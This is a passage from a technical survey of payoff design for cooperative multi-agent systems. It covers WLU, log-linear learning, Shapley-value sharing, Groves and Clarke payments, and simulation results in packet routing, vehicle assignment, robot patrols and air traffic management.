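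Redesigned payoffs can't always make every equilibrium optimal. Li and Marden show this with a six-agent counterexample, and also prove it for agents that must agree on the average of their starting values while each sees only its neighbours.

### Log-linear learning

All these guarantees assume that the agents might stop at the worst equilibrium. Log-linear learning, in which one randomly chosen agent per round makes a partly random choice, offers a way to keep WLU and avoid that. Over a long run, the team spends a share of its time at each joint action equal to

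$$\mu(a) = \frac{e^{G(a)/T}}{\sum_{a'} e^{G(a')/T}}.$$

To check this, we can compare two joint actions $a$ and $a'$ that differ only in agent $i$'s action. The agent moves from $a$ to $a'$ with probability proportional to $e^{G(a')/T}$ and back with probability proportional to $e^{G(a)/T}$, with the same constant in both directions. If the team divides its time among joint actions according to $\mu$, moves in the two directions are equally frequent, so the share of time spent on each joint action stays the same. As the temperature $T$ falls towards zero, the team spends nearly all its time on the joint actions with the highest $G$.

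In the game with values 10 and 1, a team at $T = 1$ spends 99.98% of its time at $(a, a)$, and takes about eight rounds on average to get there from $(b, b)$. The same move takes about 44,000 rounds at $T = 0.1$ and nearly a billion at $T = 0.05$, because one agent has to make a mistake that lowers the reward before the other has any reason to switch, and such mistakes are rarer at low $T$.

A moderate temperature is ideal in that game but can be far too high for a large team. Suppose each of 100 sensors chooses between its own site, worth 1, and a worthless site. At $T = 1$, only about 73 sensors watch their valuable sites at any time. At $T = 0.1$, all 100 watch them more than 99% of the time. But if the team also includes a pair of agents stuck at $(b, b)$, the pair will stay there for a very long time at $T = 0.1$.

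The choice of payoffs also matters, because log-linear learning favours the maximum of the game's potential, which may not be the maximum of $G$. Garrido-Merchán warns that noisy independent learners can settle on the equilibrium that is safer for each agent instead of the one with higher payoffs. Suppose two hunters get 10 each if both hunt a stag, a hunter after a hare always gets 7, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. With these selfish payoffs, the potential is highest when both hunt hares, which gives them 14 in total. WLU makes the total payoff the potential, so log-linear learning favours both hunting the stag, which gives them 20.

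Gairing's rule has the same problem. In the example with ten agents, its potential is 2.418 when all share the common site and 1.576 at the best arrangement, so log-linear learning would favour the worse arrangement. WLU is therefore the better choice if the agents can run log-linear learning for long enough, but Gairing's rule is safer if they will stop at the first equilibrium they reach.

The formula for $\mu$ requires that only one agent moves at a time, all its options are open to it, it knows the payoff of each, and $T$ stays fixed. Marden and Shamma (2012), in *Revisiting log-linear learning*, studied how far a designer can relax such conditions and still have the team favour the potential's maximum. Agents don't have to move equally often, because a move and its reversal both depend on the same agent's rate. But *Priority Coordination Games* (2026) found that in a game without an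 exact potential, unequal rates change which function the long-run behaviour follows, even when the noise is high.

How long the agents need was an open question for general potential games until Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an $\epsilon$-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first limit. They scale payoffs and potential to lie between 0 and 1. Let $n$ agents have $m$ actions each, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the best and second-best values of the potential. The expected potential is within $\epsilon$ of its maximum after a number of rounds that grows roughly as

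$$n^2 m^5 e^{4/T}, \qquad \text{with } \frac{1}{T} \approx \frac{1}{\max(\epsilon, \Delta)} \log \frac{m^n}{\epsilon}.$$

The dependence on $\epsilon$ is an improvement, since earlier bounds for narrower classes of games grew exponentially in $1/\epsilon$. But for ten agents with four actions each, a single best joint action, and $\epsilon = \Delta = 0.1$, the bound is still more than $10^{300}$ rounds. There are only about a million joint actions, so a central computer could try them all. The theorem gives a number of rounds that is always enough, and a real team may need far fewer.

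Every learning rule takes exponential time for some $G$. If $G$ is 1 at a single joint action and 0 everywhere else, the agents have no information about where that joint action is and can only search for it. Maddux and colleagues prove a better bound for interchangeable agents, as in the bar problem, where $G$ depends only on how many agents choose each night. This bound grows polynomially with the number of agents, though still very fast with the number of actions. They prove similar bounds for agents that compare their current action with just one random alternative, and for payoffs with small errors.

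### Groups that change together

Agents can also escape a poor equilibrium by changing their actions together, like the two robots that lift a crate. *Collaborative Decision-Making and the k-Strong Price of Anarchy in Common Interest Games* (Ferguson, Paccagnan and colleagues, 2023) defines a $k$-strong equilibrium as a joint action from which no group of up to $k$ agents can raise $G$. This is an ordinary equilibrium when $k = 1$ and the optimum when $k = n$. A $k$-strong equilibrium always exists, because no group can improve on a joint action that maximizes $G$.

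Their method compares the equilibrium with what would happen if a random group of agents switched to their actions at the optimum. They use linear programs to find the exact price of anarchy for many kinds of problem, but covering is simple enough to do by hand. Let $V_{\text{both}}$ be the total value of the sites covered at both the equilibrium and the optimum, $V_{\text{eq}}$ the value of those covered only at the equilibrium, and $V_{\text{opt}}$ the value of those covered only at the optimum. Suppose $k$ random agents switch to their actions at the optimum.

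The team gains each site in $V_{\text{opt}}$ with probability at least $k/n$ and loses each site in $V_{\text{eq}}$ with probability at most $k/n$. It loses a site in $V_{\text{both}}$ only if the agent covering it now switches and the agent that covers it at the optimum does not, which has probability at most $k(n-k)/(n(n-1))$. No group can raise $G$, so the average gain can't exceed the average loss:

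$$V_{\text{opt}} \le V_{\text{eq}} + \frac{n-k}{n-1}\, V_{\text{both}}.$$

The equilibrium therefore reaches at least $(n-1)/(2n-k-1)$ of the optimum. The bound is tight. Suppose every ordered pair of agents has a site worth 1 that the first covers at the equilibrium and the second at the optimum, and each agent has a further site worth $n-k$ that it covers only at the optimum. No group of up to $k$ agents can gain by switching, and $G$ at the equilibrium is exactly this fraction of its maximum.

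For 20 agents, the guarantee is 0.50 for individuals, 0.51 for pairs, 0.56 for groups of five and 0.66 for groups of ten. If the group size stays fixed while the team grows, the guarantee falls towards one half. Small groups can solve a problem that involves only a few agents, like the two-agent game, but they hardly improve the worst case for a large team.

Larger groups also require more computation. If each agent has four actions, a group of five has 1,024 combinations to compare. Ferguson and colleagues simulated 25 agents sharing 100 resources, where $x$ agents at a resource produced $x e^{-x/5}$ times its value, similar to the reward for one night in the bar problem. They averaged 100 runs for each group size from one to five. For the same number of moves, larger groups reached a higher $G$, both early and late. When progress was measured by evaluations of $G$ instead, smaller groups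 reached modest values sooner, but larger groups reached the highest values much more often.

Liu and colleagues consider fixed groups of agents that don't overlap. If each group chooses its actions jointly, it acts as a single player and the bound of one half still applies. The bound based on curvature can improve, because a group's combined contribution never loses a larger share of its value than a single agent's can. Computing WLU for whole groups brings this benefit only if the members of each group choose together.

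Joint moves help here because every group is trying to raise $G$. *(Submodular) Hedonic Games with Common Ranking Property* (Caskurlu and Eser, 2025) studies agents that form coalitions and care only about their own coalition's value, which all its members share equally. Even with diminishing returns, the best arrangement that no group wants to leave sometimes achieves only $1/n$ of the optimum.

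## Dividing the global reward exactly

Equal division is budget-balanced, meaning that the agents' payoffs always add up to exactly $G$, whereas WLU payoffs can add up to more or less than $G$. Whether a designer needs budget balance depends on what the payoffs are.

### When the payoffs have to add up

Budget balance matters when the payoffs are real money. Gopalakrishnan (2013), in *Characterizing distribution rules for cost sharing games*, gives the examples of landing fees for aircraft of different sizes, road taxes for vehicles that cause different amounts of wear, and towns that share the cost of a water supply. If the charges add up to less than the cost, someone else has to pay the rest. Gkatzelis, Kollias and Roughgarden, in *Optimal Cost-Sharing in General Resource Selection Games*, look for a way to divide the operating costs of transport hubs among companies. The method must cover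 each hub's cost exactly, guarantee an equilibrium, and not depend on what happens at other hubs.

A programmed agent's payoff is only a number that the agent tries to increase. Nobody has to fund it, so a team of sensors can work well even if the sum of their payoffs is far from $G$.

WLU rewards add up to less than the global reward when agents' contributions overlap, and to more when agents depend on each other. Suppose two sensors watch the same site, which is worth 3, and the reference action is "off". Each sensor gets 0, because the other would still cover the site. If instead two agents produce 10 together and nothing separately, removing either one lowers the global reward by 10, so each gets 10 and the total is 20.

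Subtracting a different term doesn't solve the problem in general. Payoffs with $G$ as an exact potential must have the form $G(a) - f_i(a_{-i})$. For $n$ agents, these add up to $G$ only if

$$\sum_i f_i(a_{-i}) = (n-1)\,G(a).$$

If two agents' payoffs are budget-balanced and have $G$ as their exact potential, then $G$ must be a function of $a_1$ plus a function of $a_2$. A given move by one agent then changes $G$ by the same amount whatever the other agent does. In the two-sensor game, where site A is worth 3 and site B is worth 2, moving sensor 1 from A to B raises $G$ by 2 if sensor 2 is at A and lowers it by 3 if sensor 2 is at B, so no budget-balanced payoffs can have $G$ as their exact potential.

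Adding a third agent can make it possible to divide $G$ exactly and keep it as an exact potential. Suppose a third sensor watches a distant site. Sensors 1 and 2 could each receive the full value of everything they cover together, and sensor 3 could receive the value of its own site minus that same amount. The payoffs add up to $G$, and $G$ is an exact potential because sensor 3 can't influence the deduction. But sensor 3's payoff depends on sites it doesn't watch, and a company in its position would be unlikely to agree to pay for them.

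### The Shapley value

In the early 1950s, Lloyd Shapley proposed a budget-balanced way to reward contributions. If the agents using a site arrive one at a time and each gets credit for the value it adds on arrival, the credits add up to the site's total value, but early arrivals may get more than late ones. The Shapley value removes this advantage by averaging each agent's credit over every possible order of arrival.

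Let $W(S)$ be the value of a site when the set of agents $S$ uses it, with $W(\emptyset) = 0$. Agent $i$'s Shapley value is

$$\sum_{T \subseteq S \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(|S|-|T|-1)!}{|S|!}\,\big[W(T \cup \{i\}) - W(T)\big].$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the agents in $T$ arrive before $i$. An agent that uses several sites gets the sum of its Shapley values. With the null action as reference, WLU credits every agent as if it had arrived last.

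The two agents who produce 10 together get 5 each, because each is the second to arrive half the time. Two sensors at site A get 1.5 each.

| Joint action | $G$ | WLU payoffs | Total under WLU | Shapley payoffs | Total under Shapley | Shapley potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (A, A) | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1.5, 1.5 | 3 | 4.5 |
| (A, B) | 5 | 3, 2 | 5 | 3, 2 | 5 | 5 |
| (B, A) | 5 | 2, 3 | 5 | 2, 3 | 5 | 5 |
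| (B, B) | 2 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1 | 2 | 3 |

The last column is an exact potential for the Shapley payoffs. When a sensor leaves a shared A for B, for example, its payoff rises from 1.5 to 2 and the potential rises from 4.5 to 5. $G$ rises by 2, so it isn't the exact potential. For each site, the potential comes from a recursion:

$$\phi(S) = \frac{1}{|S|}\Big[W(S) + \sum_{i \in S} \phi(S \setminus \{i\})\Big].$$

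One sensor at A gives $\phi = 3$, and two give $(3 + 3 + 3)/2 = 4.5$. The potential of the whole game is the sum of $\phi$ over the sites.

With these values, the potential and $G$ peak at the same joint actions. If site A were worth 5, the potential would instead peak at (A, A), where it would be 7.5, compared with 7 when the sensors split up.

The Shapley value gives the same payoffs as equal division in this game because the sensors are interchangeable. Marden and Roughgarden note that the Shapley value reduces to an equal share whenever a site's value depends only on how many agents use it. When the agents differ, equal division can leave a game with no pure equilibrium. Suppose one worker produces 4 at whichever of two sites it chooses, and a second worker produces nothing at either. Under equal division, the productive worker gets 4 alone but 2 when they share a site, while the idle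 worker gets 0 alone and 2 when they share. One of them therefore always gains by moving, as in matching pennies. The Shapley value gives the productive worker 4 and the idle worker 0 wherever they go, so neither has a reason to move.

### What each payoff costs to compute

To compute WLU for each agent, we evaluate a site's value with and without that agent. For 20 agents at the same site, this takes 21 evaluations, because the value with all 20 present is the same for every agent. The Shapley formula uses the value of every subset of the 20, which takes more than a million evaluations. Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014), in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, note that some applications have enough structure for a shortcut.

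A designer can also average each agent's credit over a sample of arrival orders. The payoffs still add up exactly to the global reward, because the credits in each order do. But an average over a few fixed orders may not guarantee a pure equilibrium, for reasons that follow from the same paper's main theorem.

### Which sharing rules guarantee an equilibrium

Gopalakrishnan and colleagues asked which sharing rules guarantee a pure Nash equilibrium, whether or not they balance the budget. Their answer applies under these conditions:

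- $G$ is the sum of the values of separate resources, and each resource's value depends only on which agents use it.
- An agent's payoff is the sum of its shares at the resources it uses, and each share depends only on who else is there.
- Resources with the same value function use the same sharing rule.
- The guarantee covers every game with the given value functions, whatever the number of resources and whatever combinations of them each agent can choose.

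The family of rules in the theorem is easiest to describe by splitting a resource's value into parts, one for each group of agents. A group's part is the value its members create jointly, beyond what its smaller subgroups account for. Site A is worth 3 with either sensor alone, and the pair's joint part is −3 because their coverage overlaps completely. The Shapley value splits each joint part equally among the group's members, so each sensor gets $3 - 1.5 = 1.5$. WLU gives every member the whole joint part, so each sensor gets $3 - 3 = 0$. WLU therefore counts the overlap twice, just as it double-counts the 10 that two agents produce together.

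A weighted Shapley value gives each agent a fixed weight and splits each group's joint part among its members in proportion to their weights. The generalised version also sorts the agents into priority classes and splits each group's joint part only among its members from the highest class present in the group.

The theorem then says that every game has a pure equilibrium if and only if every sharing rule is a generalised weighted Shapley value, with the same weights and classes throughout, of some "ground" value function. This function is simply the total that the rule pays out,

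$$W'(S) = \sum_{i \in S} f(i, S),$$

where $f(i, S)$ is agent $i$'s share when the agents in $S$ use the resource. If the rule is budget-balanced, $W'$ is the same as $W$.

WLU fits the theorem even though it isn't budget-balanced. At site A, one sensor alone receives 3, and two sensors receive 0 in total. With two sensors, each one's Shapley value for the total reward is the average of 3, for arriving first, and $0 - 3 = -3$, for arriving second. That average is 0, which is the reward WLU gives each sensor.

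A second theorem in the paper shows that the same rules can also be written as generalised weighted marginal contributions to some ground function. For the ordinary Shapley value, that function is the potential. If site A has a potential of 3 with one sensor and 4.5 with two, each sensor's marginal contribution when two share the site is 1.5, which is its Shapley payoff. A designer who wants budget balance can therefore do the exponential calculation once, in advance, and then compute each payoff from two values of the ground function.

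The proof first reduces the problem to budget-balanced rules. This is enough because agents respond only to their payoffs, so they behave exactly as they would if the total handed out were the resource's true value. The proof then uses counterexamples to eliminate the rules outside the family. One resulting condition, illustrated by the idle worker, is that an agent that contributes nothing must get nothing, and its presence must not change anyone else's share. Other conditions force the weights to be consistent. If agents 1 and 2 split their joint part equally, and agents 2 and 3 do too, then agents 1 and 3 must also split theirs equally, provided that each pair has a joint part to split. An average over a few arrival orders can break this condition.

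The only sharing rules of this kind that guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game the theorem covers are those that give potential games, or a slight generalisation of them. This is a strong reason for designers to work with potential games, although many games outside this class also have pure equilibria. Earlier results had established the limit only for budget-balanced rules with a worst-case value function, a fixed cost that doesn't depend on how many agents use the resource. The new theorem holds for any value functions the designer has.

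The theorem depends on the requirement that the rule work for every game. A designer who knows the agents' options may have other choices. For example, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues cite a rule outside the family that works for covering problems in which each agent picks only one site. They leave open how rich the agents' options must be for the theorem to hold. The theorem covers only whether an equilibrium exists, not how good it is.

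### What no fixed rule can do

*Overcoming limitations of game-theoretic distributed control* (Marden and Wierman, 2009) proved that a designer can't guarantee both that payoffs are budget-balanced and that the best joint action is an equilibrium. The journal version, *Overcoming the Limitations of Utility Design for Multiagent Systems* (Marden and Wierman, 2013), gives the conditions for this result. The payoffs must be budget-balanced, local, and scalable, which roughly means that the same rule works for any set of resources and options. Under these conditions, guaranteeing a pure equilibrium requires computing a Shapley value.

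Two sensors are enough to show the second difficulty. Suppose site A is worth 5 and the designer has fixed how two sensors at A will divide it. Whatever the division, one of them gets at least 2.5. Suppose that sensor can choose between A and a site worth 2, while the other can only choose A. $G$ is highest, at 7, when they are at different sites. But budget balance and locality mean that the sensor with the choice gets exactly 2 when alone at the second site, so it does better by moving to A, which lowers $G$ to 5.

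The argument depends on each requirement. WLU is not budget-balanced, and under it the sensor stays where it is because it would get 0 at A. The scheme with a third sensor is not local. A rule tailored to this problem could give all of the reward for A to the other sensor, but it would fail on a different problem.

The loss can be larger than in this example. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues report that, with one value function that has diminishing returns, for every choice of weights there is a game whose best equilibrium reaches only half the optimum.

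When no real money is involved, exact budget balance may not give the best worst-case guarantee. Gairing's rule for covering problems gives two agents at the same site rewards that total only about 84% of the site's value, yet it has a better guarantee than equal division. *Distributed control and game design* (2019) shows that some rules with rewards that total less than $G$ have better guarantees than smoothness, a standard proof technique, can establish. Smoothness gives only a conservative bound, so it misleadingly suggests that distributing less than $G$ can never help.

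### Adding a state

Marden and Wierman get around both limits by letting payoffs depend on a state as well as on the current joint action. Li and Marden define a state-based game as one with a set of possible states, payoffs of this kind, and a rule that determines the next state. The state can represent, for example, the moves of dummy players that follow a fixed program. Li and Marden use the state to let each agent estimate, from local information, how close the team is to breaking a shared constraint.

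A queue is a simple example of how a state can help. Suppose each site lists its agents in order of arrival, and each agent gets the value it adds to the agents ahead of it. These amounts add up to the value of the site, and each takes only two evaluations to compute, with no averaging over orders. A newcomer joins the back of the queue, so it gets its marginal contribution. In the example with a site worth 5 and a site worth 2, the sensor that has a choice would get 0 by joining the other sensor at A, so it stays at the second site and $G$ stays at 7.

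Under this scheme, the optimum is an equilibrium in every problem with diminishing returns. An agent already at a site gets at least its marginal contribution there, whatever its place in the queue. If it moves, it gets its marginal contribution at the new site. At the optimum, this can't be larger than its marginal contribution at the old site, because otherwise the move would raise $G$.

A poor arrangement can also be stable. If the sensor that has a choice reached A first, it gets 5 and won't leave, while the other sensor gets 0 and has nowhere else to go. Moving the agent at the front of each queue to the back after every round solves this. The sensor with a choice is soon at the back, where it gets 0, so it moves to the second site for 2. Under this rotation, a joint action lasts only if every agent would stay when it is at the back. Since an agent at the back gets its WLU payoff, the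 lasting arrangements are the equilibria of WLU, but the payoffs still add up to $G$ in every round. This works for agents that consider only the current round, but a company that planned ahead might accept a bad round at A while waiting for its next turn at the front.

### Groves and Clarke payments

Economists had used payoffs of the form "total minus a term I can't influence" long before WLU. In the early 1970s Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves developed payments for groups whose members know things that the organiser doesn't. Suppose an organiser has to choose an outcome $x$, which is worth $v_i(x)$ to agent $i$. Only agent $i$ knows $v_i$, so each agent reports a value function $\hat v_i$, which may be false. The organiser picks the outcome $x^*$ with the highest total reported value and pays each agent the others' reported value minus a term that depends only on the others' reports.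 Agent $i$ ends up with

$$v_i(x^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} \hat v_j(x^*) - h_i(\hat v_{-i}).$$

Agent $i$ can influence only the first two terms, and only through the choice of $x^*$. If it reports truthfully, the organiser chooses the outcome that maximises the sum of those two terms. So agent $i$ cannot gain by lying, whatever the other agents report.

Groves's payments allow any $h_i$. Clarke's version subtracts the highest total that the other agents could reach without agent $i$, whereas WLU subtracts the total they would reach without agent $i$ if their actions stayed fixed. When sensor 1 watches A and sensor 2 watches B, sensor 1's WLU payoff is $5 - 2 = 3$. Under Clarke's version, sensor 2 can move to A once sensor 1 is removed, so sensor 1 gets only $5 - 3 = 2$.

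For programmed agents, Clarke's term would be a poor choice. When the designer already knows the formula for $G$, the best total without sensor 1 is always 3, whatever sensor 2 does, and subtracting a constant removes none of the noise in the team reward. Garrido-Merchán pairs these payments with the counterfactual baselines of reinforcement learning, but the payments are meant to make honesty worthwhile, whereas the baselines make learning easier.

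Marden and Roughgarden also point out that economists who design such payments usually assume that somebody can allocate resources centrally and choose the best of several equilibria, which isn't possible in a distributed system.

WLU doesn't give self-interested agents a reason to be honest. Suppose two research groups want the same night on a telescope, which is worth 10 to the first and 7 to the second. The organiser gives the night to the group that reports the higher value. Under Clarke's payments, the winner pays the other group's reported value. If both groups are honest, the first wins, pays 7 and gains 3. If the second group reported 1,000, it would win but pay 10 for something worth 7. Suppose the organiser instead pays each group its WLU in money, calculated from the reports. If the winner were absent and the other group's action stayed fixed, the telescope would stand idle, so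 the winner's WLU is its own reported value. The second group could report 1,000 and receive both the night and 1,000.

If the designer can measure $G$ directly, a false message is just another action, and an agent that cares only about its WLU payoff gains from sending one only if that raises $G$. Self-interested agents usually care about other things too. Suppose sensor 1's owner saves 2 in running costs when the sensor watches B, and $G$ includes that saving. With sensor 2 already at B, moving sensor 1 from A to B loses 3 in coverage and saves 2, so $G$ falls by 1. The owner's WLU payment also falls by 1, but the owner keeps the saving of 2 and so gains 1. A Groves payment leaves out the owner's saving, so it would fall by 3. The owner would then lose 1 overall by moving the sensor, so it stays at A.

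Groves payments don't generally balance the budget either. The condition at the start of this section applies, with the total value of the chosen outcome in place of $G$. In the telescope example, that total is the higher of two private values, which can't be written as a function of one plus a function of the other. So no choice of the $h_i$ makes the two groups' payments cancel out for every pair of values.

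Mechanisms with a weaker guarantee can balance the budget. The one in *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints* (2015) does so at Nash equilibrium, and no agent is worse off for taking part. Its agents send short messages instead of entire value functions. But each agent's equilibrium message is its best choice only if the others send their equilibrium messages too, and agents with private information can't calculate those in advance. The paper therefore treats the equilibrium as the point where agents that repeatedly adjust their messages stop changing them. Programmed agents also usually reach equilibrium through repeated adjustment.

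## Simulations with planners and simple learners

WLU should work better than the team reward for simple learners, which see only the reward for what they did, but not for planners, which can calculate the reward each option would bring. After the bar experiments, engineers tested both kinds of agent on problems such as routing packets, assigning vehicles and managing air traffic, nearly always in simulation.

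### Packet routing

In their 2002 journal paper on Braess's paradox, Wolpert and Tumer simulated networks of five to eighteen routers. Packets arrive in waves, and each router they pass through adds a cost that depends on how busy it has been lately. The aim is to minimise the total cost.

The simulations compared two ways of routing. In the first, every router has the current cost at every other router and sends its packets along the path with the lowest cost for those packets. In the second, each router has a learner for each destination, with WLU as its reward. A router's choice affects the routers further along the path, so the counterfactual removes all the traffic heading for that destination, not just the packets at one router. The learner predicts the reward for an option from the most similar situation in its past data.

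One of the networks uses the cost formulas of the highway example, with and without the new link. The table gives the average cost per packet over 20 runs.

| Load | Cheapest path, no link | Cheapest path, with link | WLU, no link | WLU, with link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.50 | 31.00 | 55.56 | 31.00 |
| 2 | 61.00 | 52.00 | 61.10 | 51.69 |
| 3 | 66.50 | 73.00 | 66.65 | 64.45 |
| 4 | 72.00 | 87.37 | 72.25 | 73.41 |

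With light traffic the link helps everyone, but at a load of 4 it raises the cost by 21% under cheapest-path routing and by less than 2% with WLU. Across the 26 combinations of network, cost formula and load in the paper's tables, adding links raised the cost in 18 under cheapest-path routing, by up to 31%. With WLU, it raised the cost in five, by at most 7%.

These results show the advantage of an aligned payoff over a selfish one, but not that WLU beats the team reward, which Wolpert and Tumer did not test here. In these comparisons, a second program that knew the load on every router and calculated the WLU of each option exactly made about half of the learners' decisions. Wolpert and Tumer used it to stand in for a better learning algorithm. Without it, the learners did about as well as cheapest-path routing in the highway network, and worse in the largest network, where more routers had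 a choice to make. So the experiments don't support the paper's claim that WLU routers did better with less information.

The learners' rewards were also only roughly aligned with the total cost, because they covered only the current wave, while a router that is busy now adds to that cost for several waves.

### Assigning vehicles to targets

Arslan, Marden and Shamma (2007) applied WLU to a planning problem in which autonomous vehicles negotiate over which targets to pursue. Each vehicle has a certain chance of dealing with each target. If vehicle $i$ succeeds at target $j$ with probability $p_{ij}$, and the target is worth $v_j$, the vehicles that choose it contribute

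$$v_j\Big[1 - \prod_i (1 - p_{ij})\Big]$$

to $G$, where the product runs over those vehicles. A vehicle can also choose "no target", which serves as its reference action. Its WLU is then the value it adds to the target it has chosen.

Suppose two vehicles, with success probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, both choose a target worth 10. Together they contribute $10(1 - 0.5 \times 0.6) = 7$ to $G$. The weaker vehicle adds 2 to the 5 the stronger one would contribute alone. If the weaker vehicle could earn 3 at another target, it would move under WLU, and $G$ would rise from 7 to 8. Splitting the 7 equally would give it 3.5 for staying, so it would stay.

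Arslan and colleagues considered WLU alongside the team reward, equal division, and a payoff equal to the total value of the targets within a vehicle's range. The range-based payoff is an example of the local-terms formula, so it has $G$ as an exact potential, as WLU and the team reward do. Equal division generally doesn't have this property.

They also introduced two negotiation rules:

- **Regret monitoring with fading memory and inertia.** Each vehicle tracks how much better it would have done by choosing each of the other targets, giving less weight to older rounds. It sometimes repeats its last choice whatever the regrets are, so that vehicles don't keep switching at the same time.
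- **Selective spatial adaptive play.** This is a form of log-linear learning in which a vehicle compares only a few targets at a time, which saves computation when there are many.

In the simulations, the vehicles consistently reached near-optimal assignments when their payoffs were well designed. For vehicles that can calculate their payoffs, WLU, the team reward and the range-based payoff are equivalent under both rules, because the rules depend only on the payoff differences between a vehicle's options, and these are the same for all three. WLU's practical advantage over the team reward here is that a vehicle can ignore targets outside its range.

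The vehicles in this model finish negotiating before anything changes. Bakolas and Lee (2020), in *Decentralized Game-Theoretic Control for Dynamic Task Allocation Problems for Multi-Agent Systems*, point out that the negotiation rules converge only if the payoffs stay the same. Real vehicles move as they negotiate, and the effort needed to reach each target changes with their positions. In Bakolas and Lee's version, the vehicles keep negotiating on the way and recalculate their WLU whenever they change targets.

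Bakolas and Lee also subtract travel costs from the value of each task, and count the task as worth zero if the result is negative. This can create a poor equilibrium. Suppose a task is worth 10, any one vehicle is certain to complete it, and each vehicle's travel costs 6. One vehicle gives a value of 4, but two or three give zero because their combined travel costs exceed 10. If three vehicles are at the task, the value stays at zero when any one of them leaves, so each has a WLU of zero and no reason to leave. Letting the value go negative would fix this, because each departure would then save 6.

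### Robot teams that forecast one another

Smyrnakis and Veres tested a faster form of fictitious play. The standard form gives old observations as much weight as new ones. Their version uses an extended Kalman filter, a method for tracking a quantity that drifts over time, to estimate how strongly each teammate currently leans towards each action. Each robot then picks its best response to these estimates. A little random noise in the filter makes it unlikely that two robots will keep switching actions at the same moment forever.

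In the main test, 5 to 40 simulated robots had to patrol 5, 10 or 20 areas of a warehouse that held hazardous materials. The robots had different sensors and batteries, and their combined chance of detecting a threat followed the formula used for vehicles and targets. They negotiated for 50 rounds, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

Robots that ignored their teammates did very badly. With 5 or 10 areas, the new method did about as well as a genetic algorithm, a central planner that searches for a good assignment by trial and selection. With 20 areas, it did clearly better. An older form of fictitious play, which uses a filter that needs more computation, beat the new method by 3% in the largest problem. For 40 robots and 5 areas, the new method took 0.66 seconds of computing per robot, compared with 1.9 for the older filter and 2.8 for a single run of the genetic algorithm. The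 times for larger problems are less trustworthy, because the tables for 10 and 20 areas share several identical entries.

The difference was larger when two robots had to carry a heavy object along a corridor and choose the same move at every turn. They completed the route in all 100 runs with the new method and in 34% of runs with the older filter.

All the robots in the patrol test received the global reward, so the test compared only forecasting methods. The results should also hold for WLU, because fictitious play with exact payoffs leads to the same choices under WLU as under the global reward.

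Smyrnakis and Veres also tested a more local payoff. They gave 40 sensors four time slots, and each sensor chose one in which to watch for events and recharged during the others. A sensor's payoff was the expected value of the events detected within its range. This payoff has $G$ as an exact potential. Sensors could detect events up to 0.3 units away and communicate with one another up to 0.6 units away. Any two sensors that can detect the same event are therefore close enough to communicate, so each sensor has all the information it needs. The new method again did better than the older filter and used less than a tenth of the computing time. In a similar test with 20 and 50 sensors, Smyrnakis found that the new method settled after about 10 rounds, while standard fictitious play needed more than 25 and ended with a lower $G$.

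### Air traffic

In *Distributed Agent-Based Air Traffic Flow Management*, Tumer and Agogino (2007) tested simple learners on a much more realistic problem. They used FACET, a simulator of American airspace developed by NASA and used by the Federal Aviation Administration and industry. Each agent controls a "fix", a point on the ground that flight plans pass over, and sets how many miles apart aircraft must be as they approach it. A larger gap reduces congestion beyond the fix but delays the aircraft approaching it.

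$G$ is the negative of a weighted sum of two penalties. One grows with the number of late aircraft and how late they are. The other grows exponentially once a sector of airspace holds more aircraft than its official capacity. The agents were about as simple as those in the bar problem. Each kept an estimate of the reward for every gap it could set, chose the gap with the highest estimate three-quarters of the time, and picked one at random otherwise.

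The reference action represents removing the agent from the system. To calculate WLU exactly, Tumer and Agogino had to rerun the simulator for each agent, because only a simulation can give the number of aircraft that would have been in each sector under the reference action. A team of 20 agents would need 21 runs for every round of learning, compared with one for the team reward. Each run takes seconds, while calculating the penalties from the aircraft counts takes microseconds.

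They therefore developed faster estimates, which assume that the agents' effects on the aircraft counts add up and that the agents choose independently. Suppose a sector has 50 aircraft this round. In past rounds it averaged 48 when the agent set its current gap and 53 when it took its reference action. The other agents' effects should be the same in both averages, so the difference of 5 is due to this agent. If the agent had taken its reference action this round, the estimated count would be $50 - 48 + 53 = 55$, and the penalty for 55 aircraft takes almost no time to calculate.

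This estimate needs only the ordinary simulator run and a record of earlier ones. But the agent must have already tried the reference action. The assumption that effects add up is also reasonable only if few aircraft pass through more than one agent's fix, which Tumer and Agogino took into account when they arranged the agents.

Agents rewarded with WLU or one of its estimates reduced congestion by up to 45% compared with agents given the team reward, and by up to 67% compared with an industry method that simulates various changes and picks the best. These are the largest differences across the settings tested, so typical gains were smaller. The comparison with the team reward is still stronger evidence for WLU than the routing experiments, because the team reward is equally well aligned and the agents used the same learning rule.

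The amount of computation needed for simulation remained a concern. Agogino's later *Distributed Coordination of Agents For Air Traffic Flow Management* replaced FACET with a faster simulator that could cover all of American airspace, and used neural networks to estimate the rewards.

### When removing one agent changes nothing

WLU gives learners no guidance when a task needs several agents at once. Suppose examining a rock is worth 6 but takes three rovers. The first rover to reach the rock gets a WLU of zero, because $G$ is zero with or without it. The second also gets zero. When the third arrives, all three get 6. Rovers that explore at random may almost never arrive together, so they have almost no reward to learn from. The team reward has the same problem.

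Rahmattalabi, Chung and colleagues (2016), in *D++*, proposed adding imaginary agents to the counterfactual instead of removing a real one. If $a^{+m}$ is the joint action with $m$ extra copies of agent $i$, all doing what agent $i$ is doing, its reward is

$$\frac{G(a^{+m}) - G(a)}{m}.$$

A rover alone at the rock needs two copies to complete the task, so it gets $6/2 = 3$. When a second rover arrives, one copy is enough, and each rover gets 6. When the third arrives, extra copies add nothing, and the method reverts to ordinary WLU, which also gives each rover 6. The first rover now has a reason to go to the rock and wait.

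The method loses the guarantee that an increase in an agent's reward also increases $G$. If the first rover could do a small job worth 1 by itself, it would abandon that job to get 3 for waiting at the rock, and $G$ would fall by 1. Waiting eventually raises $G$ if two other rovers come, but if they are busy elsewhere the loss is permanent. The copies are also identical to the agent, so imagining more diggers doesn't help when a task needs one robot to dig and a different kind to carry.

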